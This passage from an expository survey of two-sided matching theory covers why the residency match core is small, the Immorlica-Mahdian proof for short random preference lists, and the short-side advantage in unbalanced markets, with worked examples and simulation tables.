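In an artificial market the true preferences are known, so the best and worst stable matchings for each side can be computed. The core was about as small in these markets as in the data, with on the order of one applicant in a thousand matched differently in the best and worst stable matchings. Roth and Peranson concluded that both objections were implausible.

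Their reply to the first objection assumes that short lists are truthful. The simulation fixes k at about the length of the lists applicants submit and treats every program left off a list as truly unacceptable. If applicants would accept hundreds of programs but list only 15 for strategic reasons, the core under their true preferences could be large, yet a simulation with k = 15 would still produce a small one. Strategic behaviour could make lists this short. Coles and Shorrer found that in a large uniform market, the best truncation for someone on the side that receives proposals removes nearly the whole list. Under the old algorithm, that side was mainly the applicants.

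The way the match works makes this explanation unlikely. Programs generally rank only people they have interviewed, so an applicant gains nothing by listing a program that did not interview them, and interviews take time and money. In the 1990s, applicants also paid extra to list more than 15 programs.

Lists also stayed short after 1998, when applicants began proposing and so, apart from rare complications such as couples, could no longer gain by truncating their lists. NRMP's *Impact of Length of Rank Order List on Match Results* (2026) reports that matched applicants listed an average of only 8.2 programs in 2007 and 12.0 in 2026, while unmatched applicants listed 4.6 and 3.9. The standard fee now covers 20 programs, so it does not explain why most lists are so short. These averages suggest that k = 15 was a cautious choice, since shorter lists leave more programs vacant and make the core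 even smaller.

The NRMP advises applicants to list every acceptable program, because a longer list does not reduce their chances at the programs higher up. This advice is sound when applicants propose, but under the old algorithm it would have been wrong for the dozen or so applicants a year who could gain by truncating their lists.

None of this shows that a list reflects an applicant's preferences over the whole market. Kanoria and colleagues note evidence that some participants misreport their preferences, and others may leave out options that they like but consider out of reach. For example, an applicant may not apply to a favourite program because an interview seems unlikely. Roth and Peranson's experiment measures what participants could gain by changing their lists after interviews, and it does not cover strategy in choosing where to apply.

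It is also hard to tell how much short lists contribute to the small core in the real match. The artificial markets have equal numbers on both sides and independent tastes. The real match has more applicants than positions, and its participants partly agree about which applicants and positions are desirable. Both differences tend to shrink the core. The real match also has far more vacancies than the model. In 1996, 3,547 positions, or 16 percent, stayed empty, while about 6,400 applicants had no match. The simulations show that short lists are enough to produce a core as small as the one in the data, but the real core might have been small even with longer lists.

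Ashlagi and colleagues object to the short-list assumption. The proofs that rely on it need lists short enough to leave many applicants unmatched, and those applicants should be listing more programs unless they are content to go unmatched. In the residency match, they may have too few interviews to do so.

### The conjecture

Roth and Peranson had simulations but no proof, and their claim that the core shrinks as k/n becomes small is too broad. Kanoria and colleagues found that a market behaves much as it does with complete lists once k is well above (ln n)². With a million participants on each side and lists of 1,000 programs, k/n is only 0.001, but (ln n)² is about 191, so k is well above the threshold. If the two sides are exactly equal in number, most participants should still have several stable partners.

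The simulations kept the list length k fixed while the number of applicants n grew, and Immorlica and Mahdian state the conjecture in that form. In their statement, n applicants each draw a uniform random list of k programs, n programs each rank all the applicants uniformly at random, and c_k(n) is the expected number of programs with more than one stable partner. The conjecture is that for every fixed k, the share c_k(n)/n tends to zero as n grows. Roth and Peranson left the explanation as an open problem, predicting that theorems would "surely follow", and Immorlica and Mahdian proved the conjecture in 2005.

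## The Immorlica-Mahdian theorem and its proof

Roth and Peranson's conjecture was about applicants who list k programs in uniformly random order. Immorlica and Mahdian proved a more general result that allows some programs to be far more popular than others and lets programs rank applicants in almost any way. The proof relies on the vacancies that short lists leave, because a rejection chain stops when it reaches a vacancy.

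### The popularity model

There are n applicants and n programs with one place each. The popularity distribution D gives each program a fixed probability. Each applicant draws programs from D one at a time, skipping repeats, until the list has k programs, and ranks them in the order drawn. All applicants use the same D and draw independently. Each program's probability must be above zero, since otherwise an applicant might never reach k different programs.

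Suppose there are three programs, w1, w2 and w3, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and k = 2. An applicant draws w1 first with probability 1/2. The remaining two programs have a combined probability of 1/2, so w2 comes next with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, and the list "w1, w2" has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The reverse order has probability 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The most popular program appears on 85 percent of lists, but the least popular is the first choice of one applicant in six. If all programs have the same probability, all lists are equally likely, as in Roth and Peranson's simulations.

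In this model, an applicant's first choice doesn't help predict the second, except by ruling out the program already chosen. Applicants can agree that some programs are better than others, but the model doesn't include any tendency for applicants who like one program to also like a particular other one.

The programs' lists must be complete and fixed before the applicants draw theirs, but they can otherwise be arbitrary. The programs can all rank the applicants the same way, or an adversary who knows D can choose their rankings to create as many second stable partners as possible. The theorem does not cover programs whose rankings depend on the applicants' lists, such as a hospital that favours applicants who seem keen on it.

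As before, c_k(n) is the expected number of programs with more than one stable partner. The theorem is that for every fixed k, the share c_k(n)/n tends to zero as n grows. It also holds if applicants list at most k programs instead of exactly k. Since the two sides are equal in number, the expected share of applicants with more than one stable partner also tends to zero.

### Finding all the partners of one program

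Immorlica and Mahdian test whether a program g has several stable partners by adapting the method of Knuth and colleagues, in which g rejects each stable partner in turn and accepts a new proposer only if it prefers them to everyone who has proposed to it before. Running deferred acceptance once from each side would also work, but it is awkward to analyse with random lists, because when programs propose, applicants have to compare programs they may not have drawn yet. Their procedure can end much sooner with short lists than with complete ones, because it also stops when a vacant program receives a proposal, and each applicant has only k programs to try.

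To see why the procedure finds every stable partner of g, suppose g has just rejected m. We compare the procedure with ordinary deferred acceptance in which g has cut its list just above m. The order of proposals does not affect the outcome, so we can use the same order in both. The other programs then make the same decisions in both, and g rejects everyone until an applicant it prefers to m proposes. At that point, deferred acceptance on the shortened list ends, with g matched to its worst stable partner among those it prefers to m. The procedure therefore finds g's stable partners in order from worst to best, without missing any. If the chain stops before anyone better proposes, g is unmatched in a stable matching for the shortened list. It is then unmatched in all stable matchings for that list, so it has no stable partner it prefers to m.

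Here is an example with three applicants and three programs, in which applicants list only two programs each:

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | w1 | w2 | – |
| m2 | w2 | w1 | – |
| m3 | w1 | w2 | – |
| w1 | m2 | m1 | m3 |
| w2 | m1 | m2 | m3 |
| w3 | m1 | m2 | m3 |

When applicants propose, m1 gets w1 and m2 gets w2. Both programs turn down m3, and w3 stays vacant. If w1 now rejects m1, m1 proposes to w2 and displaces m2, who proposes to w1. Program w1 accepts, so it has a second stable partner. But if m1's second choice had been w3, the chain would have ended there, and w1 would have had only one stable partner.

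### The race between g and the vacant programs

Deferred decisions let us treat this difference as random. By the time the algorithm finds the first stable matching, it has drawn only the entries it needed. In the example, it has drawn both of m3's choices but only the first choices of m1 and m2. It draws their second choices only if the rejection chain reaches them.

Suppose the three programs are equally popular. After w1 rejects m1, he draws w2 or w3 with probability 1/2 each. If he draws w3, the chain ends. If he draws w2, he displaces m2, who draws w1 or w3 with probability 1/2 each. Given the first stable matching, the probability that w1 has a second stable partner is therefore 1/4.

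In a larger market the chain can take many routes, but the proof does not need to trace them. Let X be the number of vacant programs at least as popular as g. Programs rank every applicant, so a program that is still vacant has never received a proposal. No applicant has drawn it yet, and any applicant who draws it later will propose to it, be accepted and end the chain.

Each draw is at least as likely to pick any particular one of these X programs as to pick g. So the probability that g is drawn before all of them is at most 1/(X + 1), the value it would have if g and the X programs were all equally likely to be drawn. In the example, X = 1 for program w1, so the bound is 1/2. The true probability is lower because m1 cannot propose to w1 again.

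The bound also does not account for the possibility that the chain ends when an applicant runs out of programs, and it counts any new proposal to g as a success even if g would turn it down. Ignoring g's preferences weakens the bound but allows the theorem to cover arbitrary rankings by the programs.

The assumption that programs rank every applicant matters more. If a vacant program finds some applicants unacceptable, it can reject them, and the chain continues. In the residency match, programs generally do not rank anyone they have not interviewed, so the proof applies directly only if applicants do not list programs that would reject them.

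### Counting programs that nobody lists

The next step is to show that X is usually large. It is hard to work out which programs end up vacant, but any program on nobody's list certainly will. With the programs numbered from most to least popular, let Y be the number of unlisted programs among the first g. These programs all count towards X, except g itself, which would have no stable partner if it were unlisted.

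If w is larger than k, then even after the k most popular programs are set aside, w − k of the remaining programs are at least as popular as program number w, counting w itself. Program w therefore has at most a 1/(w − k) share of the remaining probability, and its chance of being the next new name on a list is no higher than that, whichever programs the applicant has already drawn. The applicants' lists have nk entries in total, so the probability that nobody lists program w is at least (1 − 1/(w − k))^(nk). For the least popular program in a large market, this bound is about e^(−k), or 5 percent for k = 3.

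Immorlica and Mahdian simplify this to e^(−4nk/w), which is smaller but holds for every w above 2k. They then add up the probabilities for the less popular half of the first g programs to show that the mean μ of Y is at least (g/2)·e^(−8nk/g).

Even if Y has a large mean, 1/(Y + 1) can be large on average, because Y might be enormous in some markets and zero in most. To rule this out, Immorlica and Mahdian argue that the events "nobody lists program i" and "nobody lists program j" are negatively correlated, because each applicant's list has only k places and leaving j off makes more room for i.

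They make this precise with a deck of cards in which each program has a number of cards proportional to its popularity. An applicant's list is the first k different names that appear when the shuffled deck is turned over one card at a time. The list omits i if k other names come up before i does. After removing j's cards, k names other than j must come up before i, which is less likely. So an applicant who omits j is less likely to omit i. Since applicants draw independently, it is also less likely that all of them omit i if all of them omit j, and the variance of Y is therefore at most μ.

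By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a variable is at least d away from its mean is at most its variance divided by d². The probability that Y is less than half its mean is therefore at most μ/(μ/2)² = 4/μ. When Y is at least half its mean, 1/(Y + 1) is below 2/μ, and it never exceeds 1. The average of 1/(Y + 1) is therefore at most 2/μ + 4/μ = 6/μ. In a uniform market with n = 20,000 and k = 3, about 1,000 programs on average are on nobody's list, and the probability that there are fewer than 500 such programs is at most 0.4 percent.

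The card argument has a small gap when programs differ in popularity. Learning that an applicant omitted j also changes the odds of which other programs the applicant drew, so it is not quite the same as removing j's cards. But the proof doesn't need this step. Replacing one applicant's list changes Y by at most k, so by the Efron-Stein inequality the variance of Y is at most k²n/2. This is small enough for the rest of the proof to work with slightly different constants.

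### Adding up over all programs

The bound 6/μ is useless for the most popular programs, since few or no vacant programs are as popular as they are. Immorlica and Mahdian therefore set aside the 16nk/ln n most popular programs and count all of them as having several stable partners. For every other program, 8nk/g is at most (ln n)/2, so 6/μ is at most 3·ln n/(4k√n). Adding the two groups and dividing by n gives

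c_k(n)/n ≤ 16k/ln n + 3·ln n/(4k√n).

Both terms tend to zero for fixed k, which proves the theorem.

The term 16k/ln n shrinks very slowly, falling below 1 only when n exceeds e^(16k), which for k = 3 is about 7 × 10²⁰ programs. The general theorem therefore establishes the limit but gives no useful bound for any real market. The true share is probably much smaller than the bound in most cases. Where many applicants compete for a few popular programs, chains often end because someone reaches the end of their list, and the proof does not count those endings.

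### A sharper bound for uniform lists

When all programs are equally popular, every vacant program counts towards X, so there is no need to set any aside. The expected number of programs with several stable partners is at most n times the average of 1/(X + 1). Immorlica and Mahdian estimate this average by treating the applicants' draws as balls and the programs as bins.

The entries on one applicant's list are all different, whereas balls thrown at random can land in the same bin. Applicants therefore draw with "amnesia" again, discarding repeats. In a large market, k + 1 draws are nearly always enough to get k different programs. Immorlica and Mahdian give every applicant exactly k + 1 draws, or (k + 1)n balls in total, and add k² to the final bound as a rough allowance for applicants who need more. Extra balls can only reduce the number of empty bins, so including them does not overstate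 the number of vacancies.

Now throw m balls into n bins, and let Y be the number of empty bins. Immorlica and Mahdian show that the average of 1/(Y + 1) is less than e^(m/n)/n by comparing two long sums term by term. The same result follows from a symmetry argument:

1. Add one extra bin, so that the m balls fall into n + 1 bins. If any bins are empty, pick one of the empty ones at random and mark it.
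2. All n + 1 bins are equally likely to get the mark, so the extra bin gets it with probability at most 1/(n + 1).
3. The extra bin is empty with probability (n/(n + 1))^m. The balls have then fallen at random into the other n bins, Y of which are empty, so the extra bin gets the mark with probability 1/(Y + 1).
4. Therefore (n/(n + 1))^m times the average of 1/(Y + 1) is at most 1/(n + 1). Rearranging gives (1 + 1/n)^m/(n + 1), which is less than e^(m/n)/n.

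With m = (k + 1)n, this becomes e^(k+1)/n. Multiplying by n and adding the allowance shows that, on average, at most e^(k+1) + k² programs have several stable partners. This bound does not depend on n, so the average share of such programs approaches zero as the market grows.

This table gives the bound for several list lengths and compares it with a market of 20,000 programs, close to the number of positions in the 1990s residency match. The last column is a heuristic estimate, explained below.

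| List length k | Proved bound on programs | Share of 20,000 programs | Heuristic estimate of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 5 | 428 | 2.1% | 9 |
| 8 | 8,167 | 41% | 17 |
| 10 | about 60,000 | over 100% | 24 |
| 15 | about 8.9 million | over 100% | 48 |

For lists of three, the theorem guarantees that very few programs can gain by lying. For lists of 15, which Immorlica and Mahdian give as the typical length in the residency match, the bound in a market of 20,000 is hundreds of times the number of programs. It falls below the number of programs only when there are more than 8.9 million of them, and below 1 percent of that number only when there are about 890 million. The evidence that few participants can gain in a market of 20,000 with lists of 15 therefore comes from Roth and Peranson's simulations, where the share was below 0.1 percent, and from their experiments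 on the submitted lists.

The bound is weak for long lists because it counts only the programs that nobody lists. With n = 20,000 and k = 15, the expected number of these is 0.006. Far more programs are vacant because every applicant who listed them went somewhere else. Kanoria and colleagues' estimate of n·e^(−√k) vacancies gives about 400 in this market. Substituting that estimate for X in 1/(X + 1) and multiplying by n gives about e^√k programs with several stable partners, which is the last column of the table. For k = 15, this is 48 programs, or 0.24 percent. This calculation is not a proof, which would also have to show that the number of vacancies stays close to its estimated value. The result is still higher than the simulated share, largely because g turns down many of the applicants whose proposals the calculation counts.

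Immorlica and Mahdian took a step in this direction in an appendix, where the programs' lists are also uniformly random. They consider an applicant who enters after everyone else. Each proposal may go to a program that already holds someone, and such a program rejects the newcomer with probability at least 1/2. They estimate the probability that this happens k times in a row and find that an applicant stays unmatched with probability at least roughly 1/(e·k·2^k). Since there are as many programs as applicants, the same share of programs is vacant. For k = 15 this bound is about one in 1.3 million, compared with one in 3.3 million for programs that nobody lists and about one in 48 by Kanoria and colleagues' estimate. Immorlica and Mahdian note that their main bound would improve if one could show that the number of unmatched participants stays close to its mean.

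The uniform bound implies that the share tends to zero even if k grows with the market, as long as k stays below a fixed fraction of ln n.

### When a list is more than a series of separate draws

Although D can be any distribution over programs, the theorem need not hold when applicants draw whole lists from an arbitrary distribution over lists. Immorlica and Mahdian give a counterexample with k = 2. Let n be even, and pair each program i in the first half with program i + n/2 in the second half. Programs in the first half all rank the applicants m1, m2, ..., mn, and programs in the second half rank them in the reverse order. Each applicant picks a pair at random and lists its two programs in random order.

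There are n applicants and n/2 pairs of programs, so the average pair attracts two applicants. In a large market, the number of applicants per pair follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2, so a pair attracts exactly two with probability 2e^(−2), or about 27 percent. If these two are ma and mb, with a smaller than b, program i prefers ma and program i + n/2 prefers mb. With probability 1/4, each applicant's first choice is the program that prefers the other applicant. The four participants then form the two-by-two market used to prove Roth's theorem, and each has two stable partners.

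If three or more applicants pick the same pair, there is only one stable matching. Each program must get its favourite among them, because an unplaced applicant would otherwise block the matching. The share of programs with several stable partners therefore approaches 1/4 × 2e^(−2), or 6.8 percent, as the market grows. Immorlica and Mahdian state a lower bound of 1/(8e), or 4.6 percent, which is enough to show that the theorem fails here.

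About 27 percent of programs in this market are vacant, either because nobody picked their pair or because only one applicant did. But an applicant whom program i rejects can only apply next to program i + n/2, so the chain never reaches a vacancy in another pair. The example violates the assumption that applicants draw each entry from D regardless of what is already on their list. Without that assumption, the chain no longer has a fair chance of reaching a vacant program before it reaches g.

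Independence between the applicants' lists, which Karkeh Abadi and Prabhakar describe as the key assumption of the theorem, is not enough. The entries within each list must also be separate draws. In the counterexample, the lists are independent of each other and every program is equally likely to appear on them, but the theorem's conclusion still fails.

The applicants must also all draw their lists from the same distribution D. *Two-sided matching markets with correlated random preferences* (Gimbert, Mathieu and Mauras, 2019) describes a market split into groups of two applicants and two programs, where applicants and programs accept only partners from their own group. If both sides rank in random order, each applicant's list consists of separate draws, but applicants in different groups draw from different distributions. Each group is one of the 16 two-by-two markets counted earlier, so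 in 1/8 of the groups everyone has two stable partners. No program is ever vacant, so a chain can't end early by reaching a vacant one. Real applicants who will work in only one region split the market in a similar way, although regions are usually much larger than these groups.

### From the 2003 report to the 2015 article

Immorlica and Mahdian first published the result as an MIT technical report in July 2003 and presented it at a conference in 2005, both times under the title *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability*. The journal version, *Incentives in Large Random Two-Sided Markets*, appeared in June 2015. Its abstract, as reproduced in the University of Utah's bibliography of the journal, states the same main theorem but narrows two of its consequences.

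The 2003 and 2005 abstracts say that truth-telling is, with high probability, the best response for "a given player" when everyone else is truthful. The 2015 abstract says "a random player" instead. It also says that truthful reporting is an approximate equilibrium when participants do not know each other's lists, but only for uniformly random preferences.

An example shows that the first change was necessary. Suppose programs A and B each have 45 percent of the popularity, and all the others share the remaining 10 percent. Program A ranks m1 first and m2 second, while B ranks m2 first and m1 second. An applicant's list starts with B and then A with probability 0.45 × 0.45/0.55, or about 37 percent, and the reverse order is equally likely. So there is about a 14 percent chance that m1's list starts with B and then A, while m2's starts with A and then B. All four then have two stable partners,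 and if applicants propose, A can gain by truncating its list, however large the market is.

This does not contradict the theorem, because A is only one program among n and hardly affects the average. In a large market, a program known to be popular may have a considerable chance of having several stable partners, even though a program picked at random is very unlikely to. So may m1, who is at the top of a popular program's list. With uniform lists, the bound on 1/(X + 1) is the same for every program, and the probability of having several stable partners tends to zero for each participant separately.

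The model remains in use. *Longer Lists Yield Better Matchings* (2025) calls it the closest to its own, and Gimbert and colleagues report that Kojima and Pathak extended the results to schools with many places. In 2023, the 2005 paper received SIGecom's *Test of Time Award*, a prize for influential work in economics and computation, for "explaining an apparent gap between the theory and practice of matching markets". It shared the award with Ashlagi and colleagues' article on unbalanced markets, which builds on Immorlica and Mahdian's algorithm to study markets where everyone submits a complete list and vacancies arise because programs outnumber applicants.

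## Unequal numbers on the two sides

In Immorlica and Mahdian's model, rejection chains end early because short lists leave many programs vacant. In the 2017 version of their article, Ashlagi and colleagues use complete uniform lists and show that a single vacancy is enough to end the chains early. With 1,000 applicants and 1,000 programs, about 95 percent of participants have several stable partners. Adding one program cuts this to about 12 percent. The applicants, now the smaller side, get good matches and the programs get poor ones, whichever side proposes.

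Ashlagi and colleagues compare this to a market in which 100 sellers each have an identical item that they value at 0, and 100 buyers each value an item at 1. Any price between 0 and 1 is then possible, but adding a 101st seller drives the price down to 0. The comparison is incomplete, because the vacant program would take any applicant but only a few applicants want it. For the matching to be stable, those few must have programs they prefer to the vacant one, which leaves their programs with applicants they like less. Those programs would then prefer many other applicants to the ones they have, so these other applicants must also have good matches, and the same reasoning applies through the rest of the market.

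### Why one extra program matters

Suppose n applicants propose to n + 1 programs, and program w rejects everyone. The best applicant it rejects is its best stable partner, because w would reach the same applicant by rejecting its stable partners one at a time. The n applicants exactly fill the n other programs, so the procedure ends once each of these programs has received a proposal. By the coupon collector's argument, only about H_n applicants have proposed to w by then. For n = 1,000 that is 7 or 8, so even w's best stable partner has an average rank of more than 100 on w's list.

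With equal numbers of applicants and programs, n applicants would compete for the n − 1 programs other than w. The procedure could not end until someone had applied to every program, so many more applicants would apply to w. Cai and Thomas (2019) use this approach in their short proof in *The Short-Side Advantage in Random Matching Markets*, where they describe a participant on the longer side as "essentially unneeded".

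The applicants' ranks come from a similar count. When applicants propose, the procedure ends once n of the n + 1 programs have received a proposal. They no longer need to reach the last program, which would take about n draws by itself, so they make about H_n − 1 proposals each, or 6.5 for n = 1,000.

Suppose there are n applicants and n + s programs, and let r = ((n + s)/n)·ln((n + s)/s). Ashlagi and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the applicants' average rank is at most about r in every stable matching, and the average rank for matched programs is at least about n/(1 + r). The applicants do about as well as if they took turns, in random order, choosing any remaining program regardless of the programs' preferences. With 5 percent more programs than applicants, r is about 3.2, and the programs do only about twice as well as with random partners.

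The following averages come from their simulations of 1,000 markets for each row, all with 1,000 applicants.

| Programs | Applicants' average rank, applicants propose | Applicants' average rank, programs propose | Applicants with several stable partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 203.8 | 207.5 | 1.9% |
| 995 | 181.4 | 187.6 | 3.5% |
| 999 | 136.2 | 155.1 | 12.3% |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 137.3 | 94.5% |
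| 1,001 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 12.2% |
| 1,005 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.4% |
| 1,010 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 2.0% |

Which side proposes makes a large difference only in the middle row. With one program too few, applicants do about as badly when they propose as they do in the balanced market when programs propose.

### From one extreme matching to the other

Ashlagi and colleagues prove that most participants have only one stable partner by starting from the applicants' best stable matching and working towards the programs' best. They extend Immorlica and Mahdian's procedure, which tests one program at a time, by keeping a set S of programs whose best stable partners are already known.

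1. Run deferred acceptance with applicants proposing, and put the vacant programs in S.
2. Pick a program w outside S and have it reject its partner, which starts a rejection chain.
3. If an applicant whom w prefers to its old partner proposes to it, w has found a better stable partner. Keep the new matching and return to step 2.
4. If a program in S accepts a proposal, undo the chain. Every program on it already had its best stable partner, so add them all to S.
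5. Stop when S contains every program.

Step 4 works because a chain that enters S can only follow the path of an earlier chain to a vacancy. The step also requires that no program appear on the chain twice. If the chain returns to a program with an applicant whom the program prefers to its best stable partner so far, the loop between the two visits is itself an improvement. The algorithm keeps that improvement and removes the loop from the chain.

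With one vacancy, each proposal is about equally likely to reach the vacant program or w. The vacant program accepts anyone, but w accepts only an applicant it prefers to all its earlier proposers. With 1,000 applicants, w has had about 6.5 proposals, so a newcomer beats them all about one time in 7.5. The chain is therefore about 7.5 times as likely to end at the vacancy as at w, which gives w a second stable partner with probability about 1/8.5, or 12 percent. With s vacancies, the same reasoning gives about 1/(1 + s(r + 1)), where r is the number of proposals w has had in that market. For s = 10, this is 1.8 percent. Both figures are close to the simulated ones.

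The proof also uses S to handle overlapping chains. The first chain to reach the vacancy takes about n proposals. According to Ashlagi and colleagues, about √n programs remain on it after the loops are removed, and all of them join S. A later proposal reaches S with probability about 1/√n, but reaches w with probability only 1/n. Most later chains therefore end in S, which grows quickly.

That first long chain also explains the gap between 6.4 and 7.4 in the table. Nearly all of its roughly n proposals belong to loops, and each such proposal moves an applicant one place down their list, so together they raise the average rank by about 1.

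The share of participants with several stable partners falls slowly as the market grows. With one extra program, it averages 15 percent for 100 applicants, 9.4 percent for 10,000 and 6.6 percent for a million. With ten extra programs, the average for a million applicants is 0.8 percent. Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno prove a weaker bound in *Online Appendix to Unbalanced Random Matching Markets*. They show that when the number of applicants n is large enough, the share is very likely below 1/√(ln n), which would be 27 percent for a million applicants. The share also varies a lot between individual markets. With 1,000 applicants and one extra program, its standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, nearly as large as the average.

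The pattern also holds when programs have several places. With 200 programs of five places each and 1,000 applicants, 90 percent of applicants have several stable matches. The share falls to 12 percent with 1,001 applicants and 7 percent with 999.

### The consequence for incentives

In the uniform model with equal numbers, nearly every program appeared able to gain by truncating its list when applicants propose, but this now looks like a special case. In simulations with 40 programs and 20 to 60 applicants, the core is large only when the number of applicants is 40 or very close to it.

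Ashlagi and colleagues also prove that honesty is an approximate equilibrium under every stable mechanism if participants know only their own preferences and there is an upper limit on how much any partner can be worth to them. For any ε > 0, nobody in a large enough unbalanced market can expect to gain more than ε by lying if everyone else is honest. Because all lists are uniform and independent, participants learn nothing from their own list about whether they have a second stable partner. Each participant's probability of having one therefore equals the expected share of participants on their side who do, and a lie can gain at most that probability times the value of the best possible partner. With 1,000 applicants and 1,001 programs, this limit is about 12 percent of that value.

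The result also offers another explanation for the small core in the residency match. In 1996 there were about 2,100 more applicants than positions. If we treat each position as a separate program and assume complete, uniformly random preference lists, the rough formula above implies that about one participant in 8,000 has more than one stable partner. This is below the upper bounds that Roth and Peranson found. An imbalance of this size would therefore be enough to make the core small even if preference lists were not short.

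The core can be large despite unequal numbers if tastes are not uniform. Ashlagi and colleagues give the example of 41 applicants and 40 programs, where all the programs rank the same applicant last. That applicant is unmatched in every stable matching and has no effect on the others. The other 40 applicants and the 40 programs form a balanced market with a large core.

### When the longer side proposes

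The earlier proofs follow proposals by the shorter side, which soon finds enough partners. They cover proposals by the longer side indirectly, by showing that the longer side does badly in every stable matching. *A Direct Proof of the Short-Side Advantage in Random Matching Markets* (Mauras, Prałat and Vetta, 2025) directly analyses deferred acceptance with n programs and n + 1 proposing applicants.

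This procedure ends only when all n programs have rejected the same applicant. In the simulated market with 999 programs, the first 999 applicants are all tentatively matched after about 7,500 proposals. The last applicant then starts a chain of rejections that no vacancy can end, and the applicants have made about 137,000 proposals by the time every program has rejected one of them. The proof shows that the total grows like n²/ln n instead of n ln n.

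Let c = 18. A program "likes" the top c·ln n applicants on its list, and it becomes "popular" once it has received n/(5c·ln n) proposals.

1. With high probability, at least (c/2)·ln n programs like each applicant.
2. Suppose the procedure ends with fewer than (c/4)·ln n popular programs. Then at least (c/4)·ln n unpopular programs like the applicant left over, and yet all of them hold someone they prefer.
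3. An unpopular program has had so few proposals that, on average, at most 1/5 of a proposal comes from the applicants it likes. It therefore holds one of them with probability below 1/5. The probability that all the unpopular programs in step 2 do so is so small that, with high probability, it does not happen for any applicant.
4. So at least (c/4)·ln n programs must become popular before the procedure ends. Together they receive at least about n/20 proposals.
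5. A group of that size normally gets a share of only about (c·ln n)/(4n) of all proposals. For it to receive n/20, the applicants must make a number of proposals of order n²/ln n, or n/ln n each.

With that many proposals, all but a few programs end up with an applicant whose rank is of order ln n. The popular programs are not a random group, so step 5 has to rule out every group of that size. This requires a constant of 100e²⁰⁰, which Mauras and colleagues did not try to reduce. Because the constant is so large, the lower bound on the number of proposals per applicant exceeds 1 only for markets with more than about 10⁹² programs. The proof gives the rate of growth and shows where the extra proposals come from, but we have to rely on the simulations for actual ranks.

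### How long the lists must be

These results assume complete lists. Kanoria, Min and Qian's *The Competition for Partners in Matching Markets* (2025), the journal version of their work on short lists, finds that when each applicant lists only k random programs, the shorter side keeps its advantage only if k is above roughly (ln n)².

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the programs receive r proposals each on average.

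- A share of about e^(−r) of programs receives no proposal and stays vacant.
- A proposal leads to a lasting match with probability of about 1/r, so an applicant fails with all k programs with probability of about e^(−k/r).
- If the two sides are nearly equal in number, they must have nearly equal numbers of unmatched participants. So r is close to k/r, which means that r is about √k.

Applicants then get about their √k-th choice on average. About √k of the k or so applicants who listed a program propose to it, and the best of these also ranks about √k-th among all those who listed it. Neither side has an advantage, and about n·e^(−√k) participants on each side stay unmatched. Adding one participant makes little difference when hundreds are already unmatched.

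This number falls below 1 when k exceeds (ln n)². Above that threshold, everyone on the shorter side finds a partner, and the pattern is the same as with complete lists. The shorter side's average rank is about ln n and the longer side's is about k/ln n.

Kanoria and colleagues proved that the two sides do equally well when k is much smaller than (ln n)², and that the shorter side has the advantage when k is much larger. They also simulated markets with up to 2,500 programs and one fewer applicant, and found that the two sides' average ranks began to diverge when k was very close to (ln n)², which is about 48 for n = 1,000. The market is already well connected with lists of ten, since nearly any two applicants either share a program or each share one with the same third applicant. In the market with buyers and sellers, by contrast, one surplus seller can drive the price to 0 once each seller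 can trade with slightly more than ln n buyers, or about 7 for n = 1,000.

Potukuchi and Singh (2024), in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets with Partial Preferences*, determined how long preference lists must be for a perfect stable matching, meaning one that matches everyone on the smaller side. With n participants on each side, the threshold is (ln n)². With high probability, no stable matching is perfect if lists are shorter than this by any fixed percentage, and every stable matching is perfect if they are longer by any fixed percentage. With n programs and n + s applicants, where s is small compared with n, the threshold is ln n · ln((n + s)/(s + 1)).

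Their proof depends on which happens first in deferred acceptance: every program receives a proposal, or s + 1 applicants exhaust their lists, which leaves a program vacant. It takes about ln n proposals per program to reach them all. By then, a share of about e^(−k/ln n) of the n + s applicants have exhausted their lists, and setting their number equal to s + 1 gives the formula.

A surplus of applicants therefore greatly reduces the list length needed. Potukuchi and Singh (2025) apply the formula to the 2024 residency match, which had about 50,500 registered applicants and 41,500 positions. They report a threshold of about 19 programs (the formula gives 18), compared with 113 if the numbers of applicants and positions were equal. The standard fee covers 20 programs, and they call the closeness of the two figures "fortuitous". For 2026, with 48,050 applicants and 44,344 positions, the formula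 gives 27.

### Why real markets look less stark

Kanoria and colleagues know of no data in which a small imbalance leaves the shorter side vastly better off, though the effect should be easy to see in real markets if one extra participant could turn a seventh choice into a 136th. They add that most people who run matching platforms know they cannot transform one side's results by slightly changing the number of participants.

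Kanoria and colleagues attribute this mainly to short lists. For n = 20,000, the threshold (ln n)² is about 98, but by their figures applicants in the residency match list only about 11 programs on average, and Roth and Peranson's simulations used lists of only 15. Kanoria and colleagues also examined high school admissions in a large American city, where the threshold is about 126. The roughly 75,000 students there listed 6.9 programs on average and could list at most 12. When Kanoria and colleagues varied the imbalance in these data, the results changed only gradually.

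Students in one city tend to apply to the same schools, so the uniform model might understate how closely connected this market is. Kanoria and colleagues checked this by measuring how many pairs of students had a program in common. About 10 percent did, roughly the same share as in a random market with 500 participants per side and lists of seven. The threshold list length for that smaller market is about 40, still far above seven.

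They also propose a test that uses only basic totals. The shorter side has a large advantage if its number of unmatched members is smaller than the difference in size between the two sides. In the 1996 residency match, there were about 2,100 fewer positions than applicants, but 3,547 positions stayed empty. By this test, the hospitals had no large advantage from being on the shorter side, although the imbalance was large enough to make the core small.

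Shared tastes also weaken the effect. Suppose 39 applicants all rank 40 programs in the same order. They fill the top 39 programs, so on average they get their 20th choice, whereas with independent tastes they would get their 3rd or 4th. In simulations by Ashlagi and colleagues, the short side's advantage shrinks gradually as tastes become more similar. It also shrinks when participants on the longer side find more partners unacceptable.

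When some programs are better than others, it may be unclear which side is short. Ashlagi and colleagues describe a market with 30 applicants, 20 top programs and 20 middling ones, in which every applicant prefers any top program to any middling one. Programs outnumber applicants overall, but the top 20 do well because they can choose among 30 applicants. The ten applicants they turn down can then choose among 20 middling programs. When preferences are correlated on both sides, the short side's advantage can disappear. *Random Matching Markets with Correlated Preferences* (2026) shows that in a large market even a weak correlation leads to matches between participants of similar rank, whichever side is short.

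## Shared tastes: popularity, correlation and the size of the core

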